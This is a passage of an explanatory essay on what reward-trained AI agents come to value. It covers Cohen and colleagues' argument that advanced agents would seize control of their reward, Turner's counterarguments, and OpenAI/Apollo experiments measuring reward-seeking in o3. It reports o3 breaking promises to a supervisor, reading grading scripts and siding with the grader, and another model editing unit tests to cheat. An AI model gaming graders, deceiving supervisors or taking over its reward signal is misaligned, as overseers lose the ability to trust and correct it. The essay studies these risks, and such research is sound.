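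The Twin Earth problem remains after the change of framework, because we can still ask whether the twin robots are considering the same proposition when each considers "I have gold". The new framework improves on the old one by removing the need to match every program with a world, but it assumes that the agent's propositions are about something.

### An offer of a perfect illusion

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted. Once inside, they would believe everything was really happening. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, because they want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them.

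Suppose someone makes the prospecting robot a similar offer. If it accepts, it will see itself find gold on every dig, its simulated assays will all confirm the gold, and it will forget that it accepted. If it refuses, it will keep digging and get a yellow image half the time and gold 45% of the time. The robot decides before it enters the simulation, using its present model.

| What the utility function values | Refuse | Accept | Choice |
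|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow images | 0.5 | 1 | Accept |
| The variable "gold" in its present model | 0.45 | 0 | Refuse |
| The metal it met in training | 0.45 | 0 | Refuse |
| Anything that plays the role of gold | 0.45 | 1 | Accept |

The second and third rows describe the sceptic's view and the realist's view of the same robot. Even if the robot values only a variable in its model, as the sceptic insists, it turns down the machine, because its model predicts that the illusion will contain no gold. This choice depends on whether the robot evaluates the offer with its current model, not on what the variable refers to.

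The fourth row is different. If gold is whatever stands in the right relations to everything else the robot deals with, then records in the simulator qualify, because they produce yellow images, register as heavy and pass assays. The robot therefore chooses to enter the machine. A designer who relied on structure alone to identify gold would get this result even if the utility function never mentioned observations.

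On the Jeffrey–Bolker view, the robot compares "I accept and see yellow, but have no gold" with "I refuse and keep digging", and refuses if it ranks the second higher. To make this comparison, it must be able to entertain the first proposition, which a robot can't do if its propositions concern only images.

A robot trained in a simulator would face the offer in reverse. Its samples of "gold" were computer records, so the contact account implies that it values those records and that real gold is the imitation. Its designer presumably wanted it to mine real gold. The designer could instead define gold by its role, which covers both the records and the metal, but then the robot would also accept the illusion.

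The twin robots show when a theory of reference can change what an agent does. As long as neither knows that there are two metals, they have the same code and memory and make the same choices. Now suppose someone tells both robots about the two metals and tells each where it trained. Each has to decide how its old utility for yellow metal applies to the two metals. If their code makes them value whatever metal they met in training, one will look for gold and the other for the look-alike, but if it makes them value whatever their designer calls gold, both will look for gold.

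## What does an agent trained on rewards come to value?

To train an agent on rewards, designers write a program that scores its behavior, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent's internal parameters to make high-scoring behavior more common. Because nobody writes a utility function for the agent, the designers then have to find out by experiment what it values.

It is hard to tell what an agent trained on rewards values, because the rewards usually fit more than one goal. Suppose an assayer checks a prospecting robot's hopper each evening and records a reward for every nugget of gold. A robot that wants gold will dig, and so will one that wants the assayer to record rewards. As long as the assayer makes no mistakes and the robot can't reach the record, both earn the same reward, so nothing in the rewards favors either goal. Training can also produce a goal that nobody considered. *Measuring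 Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. Because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin.

### The number on the box

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would come to value the recorded reward. In their example, a magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

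One of the argument's six premises is that the agent can form hypotheses about its environment, including where its rewards come from, at least as well as a person can. Two hypotheses about its rewards fit everything it has observed. One is that its reward equals the number on the box, and the other is that its reward equals the number the camera records.

The agent must also have no strong initial bias against the camera hypothesis. Cohen grants that an agent that had only ever seen chess boards might have such a bias, because a world that consists of a chess board is much simpler to describe than a planet with a computer that simulates chess and a memory cell that records who won. But an agent that works in the physical world needs to understand computers and cameras anyway, so Cohen expects the camera hypothesis to require little extra description.

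Two more premises are that the agent rationally weighs the benefits and drawbacks of learning, and that it can test the hypotheses with little effort. For example, it could hold a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. As The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains, the agent would then receive the number on the paper, which would refute the box hypothesis. The result can't be 0.6, because the reward comes from the camera. Cohen and colleagues conclude that no observation can refute the idea that people wanted the reward itself to be sent.

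Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 1%, normally gets 0.6 per step, and has to give up one step's reward to run the test. If the camera hypothesis is true, it can get 1 per step from then on, a gain of 0.4. With N steps left, the expected gain is

0.01 · 0.4 · N = 0.004N

This exceeds the loss of 0.6 once N is greater than 150. An agent that planned only ten steps ahead wouldn't do this. Cohen and colleagues discuss such short-sightedness, or myopia, as a possible remedy, along with risk aversion and imitating people, but they have concerns about each.

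Finally, the agent must be able to take control of its reward and keep it. Cohen and colleagues assume that an agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out. They also assume that an advanced agent will probably beat a weaker opponent if winning is possible. The agent would then compete with people for energy, because it could always use more to protect its camera. Cohen has proposed an exception. An agent sealed in a room with its operator until each task ends might have no way to take control of its reward.

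In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen says designers can't easily avoid this problem by telling the agent in words to improve the world and ignore the reward, because there is no clear way to turn such a sentence into a program that picks actions accordingly. Language models do now follow written instructions, but they learn this partly from rewards, so it is still unclear whether a model aims to follow the instruction or to get credit for following it.

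Critics mostly accept that an advanced agent could form the camera hypothesis, but they dispute whether it would care. One critic replied to Cohen with the example of a monk who predicts that a drug would feel better than any meditation but refuses it because it would change what he lives for. The box argument assumes that the agent is trying to maximize its reward and only has to work out what the reward tracks.

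### Reward as a cause of behavior

The AI researcher Alex Turner rejected this assumption in 2022. He argued that reward shapes a trained agent but doesn't generally become its goal.

Turner starts from what the training algorithm does with the reward. He has in mind policy-gradient methods, which let the agent act and then adjust its parameters. In the simplest version, the adjustment is

α · R · ∇ log π(a | h)

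Here π(a | h) is the probability the agent's policy gives to action a after history h, and R is the reward that followed. The gradient, ∇ log π(a | h), is the direction in which to change the parameters to make a more probable, and α is a small constant. R affects the size of the change but isn't an input to π, so an agent can earn high rewards without representing reward.

In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do this, and these are mostly about trash. If the robot later learns what the button does, it can predict that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and doesn't clean. If it already cares about cleaning, it will leave the button alone. Hibbard's agent keeps its utility function for the same reason.

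Turner argues that training an agent for high reward need not make it want reward, because the training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the room, for instance, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, natural selection favored people who left many descendants, yet few people make that their main aim.

Turner accepts that AIXI maximizes reward by definition, but he doubts that trained systems come to resemble it as they become more capable. According to the forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern objected that reward is the target of a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The best candidates are algorithms that search through possible plans and compare their predicted rewards.

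Even these algorithms may not pursue the reward itself. *Reward Function Design* points out that one common type of planning agent generally evaluates its plans with a learned value function, its own estimate of future reward. Training makes this estimate roughly right for familiar plans, but the estimate could be much too high or too low for an unfamiliar plan, such as taking over the assayer's record.

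Cohen replies that some tasks can't be done well without pursuing reward. One example is an agent that gets 50 tries at each of a series of unfamiliar video games. It has to form theories about what earns points, test them, and act on the best one. Cohen argues that an agent that has learned this strategy will find that it works elsewhere too. The example shows that a very general agent must be *able* to pursue reward, but not what the agent will do when the reward and the task conflict. For example, someone who wants to win a game may have no interest in hacking the scoreboard.

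Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments, that an agent would acquire other values before it had any thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. Wyeth and Hutter note that the most advanced AI systems now learn mainly by predicting text, though reinforcement learning also plays a role. That text includes long discussions of reward, so a model can already have the concept when reinforcement learning begins. Turner now considers reward-directed agents more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce them.

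He has also proposed a test for a true reward optimizer, which is that it would reliably skip the task when doing so earned more reward, and would try to influence the reward signal itself. A model that hard-codes the answers to a set of unit tests, the small programs that check whether code works, doesn't meet this standard, because it may only have learned an unintended way to do the task.

### Why having a model doesn't settle the goal

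*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that achieves a wide enough range of goals must have a model of the world. A model-based utility has to be defined on such a model, and an agent whose training only strengthened useful habits might otherwise lack one.

Their agent receives a goal along with its history. The goal can be a sequence of steps (reach the quarry, dig, find yellow metal) or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. The environment has finitely many states and its rules never change. The agent can see which state it is in and can always get from any state to any other.

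An outsider can then recover those rules by offering the agent either-or goals. Suppose someone gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can raise a red flag and then find yellow metal in at most k of its next 100 digs, or raise a blue flag and then find it in more than k. A competent robot raises the flag for the likelier outcome. If digging turns up yellow metal half the time, the robot will switch from blue to red when k reaches about 50, and dividing the switching point by 100 gives the probability. Richens and colleagues prove that for a true probability P, the error of such an estimate is at most

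√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P = 0.5 and the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible one, the error is at most 0.1 at depth 101 and 0.01 at depth 10,001. The result doesn't extend to agents that are good only at reaching immediate outcomes, since the probabilities can't be worked out from their choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments with hidden states.

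Richens and colleagues' method can't discover what an agent wants, because the person using it supplies the goals. They contrast it with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goal from its behavior and a model of the world, whereas their method infers the model from the agent's behavior and goals. A very general robot could fill its hopper when someone asks for gold and alter the assayer's record when someone asks for that. We couldn't infer from these abilities which it would do unprompted.

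The theorem gives some support to Cohen's premise about hypotheses, since a general agent has to model the record if the record is part of its environment. But the support is weak for rare events. If the assayer misjudges one nugget in 10,000, the permitted error for the same agent at depth 101 is about 0.002, which is 20 times the probability of a misjudgment. An agent could therefore meet this standard of competence without having learned anything about the cases in which the reward does not match the gold.

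### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research tried to separate the two goals by changing what a model believes. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on its beliefs about what earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its output.

Reward-seeking is sometimes visible without any special method. When a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training for a random odd number, in a prompt that also contained stray text about a grader that rewarded even numbers, the model answered 4. But models often treat such a prompt as a possible test, and then choose whatever the tester seems to want.

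The researchers therefore put the beliefs into the model through further training. Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes how they trained each copy of a model on roughly 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles, memos and textbook pages. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain feature and a rival authority prefers the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

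gap = (rate of the feature when the grader favors it) − (rate of the feature when the rival favors it)

A positive gap means the model's choices favor the grader. The rival is needed because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for the users' sake.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of o3 from different stages of one training run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The features were neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The rivals were users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap between the grader and each rival grew in the grader's favor from the early to the late versions. When the documents paired two rivals with each other, the gap changed much less. The trend was not uniform, and the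 evidence for it was mixed on two of the four main evaluations.

Another experiment made the model choose between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use an editing tool it needed for the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap |
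|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read the documents, so the 87% isn't evidence that they made it more dishonest. The 9% is more striking because it shows how much of the model's dishonesty disappeared once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The same pattern appeared in a test that tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

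To check the method, the researchers trained three other models to please a known authority. The method identified the right authority in most cases, though it often failed for the model trained to please users. They also tested a model that Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained with rewards until it cheated by editing unit tests. That model's average gap in the grader's favor on one coding feature was 86 points, versus 33 for the original model. The o3 trend comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs.

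### Which kind of utility is it?

The o3 results suggest that training on rewards does not leave a model caring only about its tasks. The model's beliefs about the grader often influenced it more than its beliefs about what its developers wanted, and this became more common as training went on. Some versions also searched for the grading script and read it. This resembles the curiosity about the source of reward that Cohen and colleagues predict, although reading a script is much less drastic than seizing control of it.

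o3 does not necessarily have an observation-based utility function. AIXI receives its reward as part of each observation. In the policy-gradient training that Turner describes, however, the algorithm uses the reward to adjust the model after an attempt, and the model need not see it. A model that values the grader's approval may therefore value something it never observes, just as the prospecting robot may value gold that it can't assay. The model's utility function would then be world-directed, but directed at the grader instead of the task.

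Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish models that value approval for its own sake from models that seek it for another reason, such as to avoid modification. Other experiments could help. The table compares four simple goals and assumes the model has a display that normally shows its true grade.

| What the model values | Sides with the grader against its developers | Would fake a pass on its display after a real fail | Still seeks approval once grades can't lead to changes in it |
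|---|---|---|---|
| What its developers want | No | No | No |
| The grader's approval | Yes | No | Yes |
| A high score on its display | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the display still works |
| Staying unmodified | Yes | No | No |

The o3 experiments cover only the first of these comparisons, where three of the four goals lead to the same answer. The faked-display comparison is closest to the paint on the robot's lens, and only it identifies a model that values what it observes. Running it would require a model that believes the display and the grade can differ and doesn't suspect it is being tested.

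A trained model may also have no single goal. It might try to please users in ordinary conversation but think about graders when a coding task resembles its training. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs. Dewey's construction would still give a history-based utility function that fits whatever the model does, but it couldn't predict what the model would do in a new setting.
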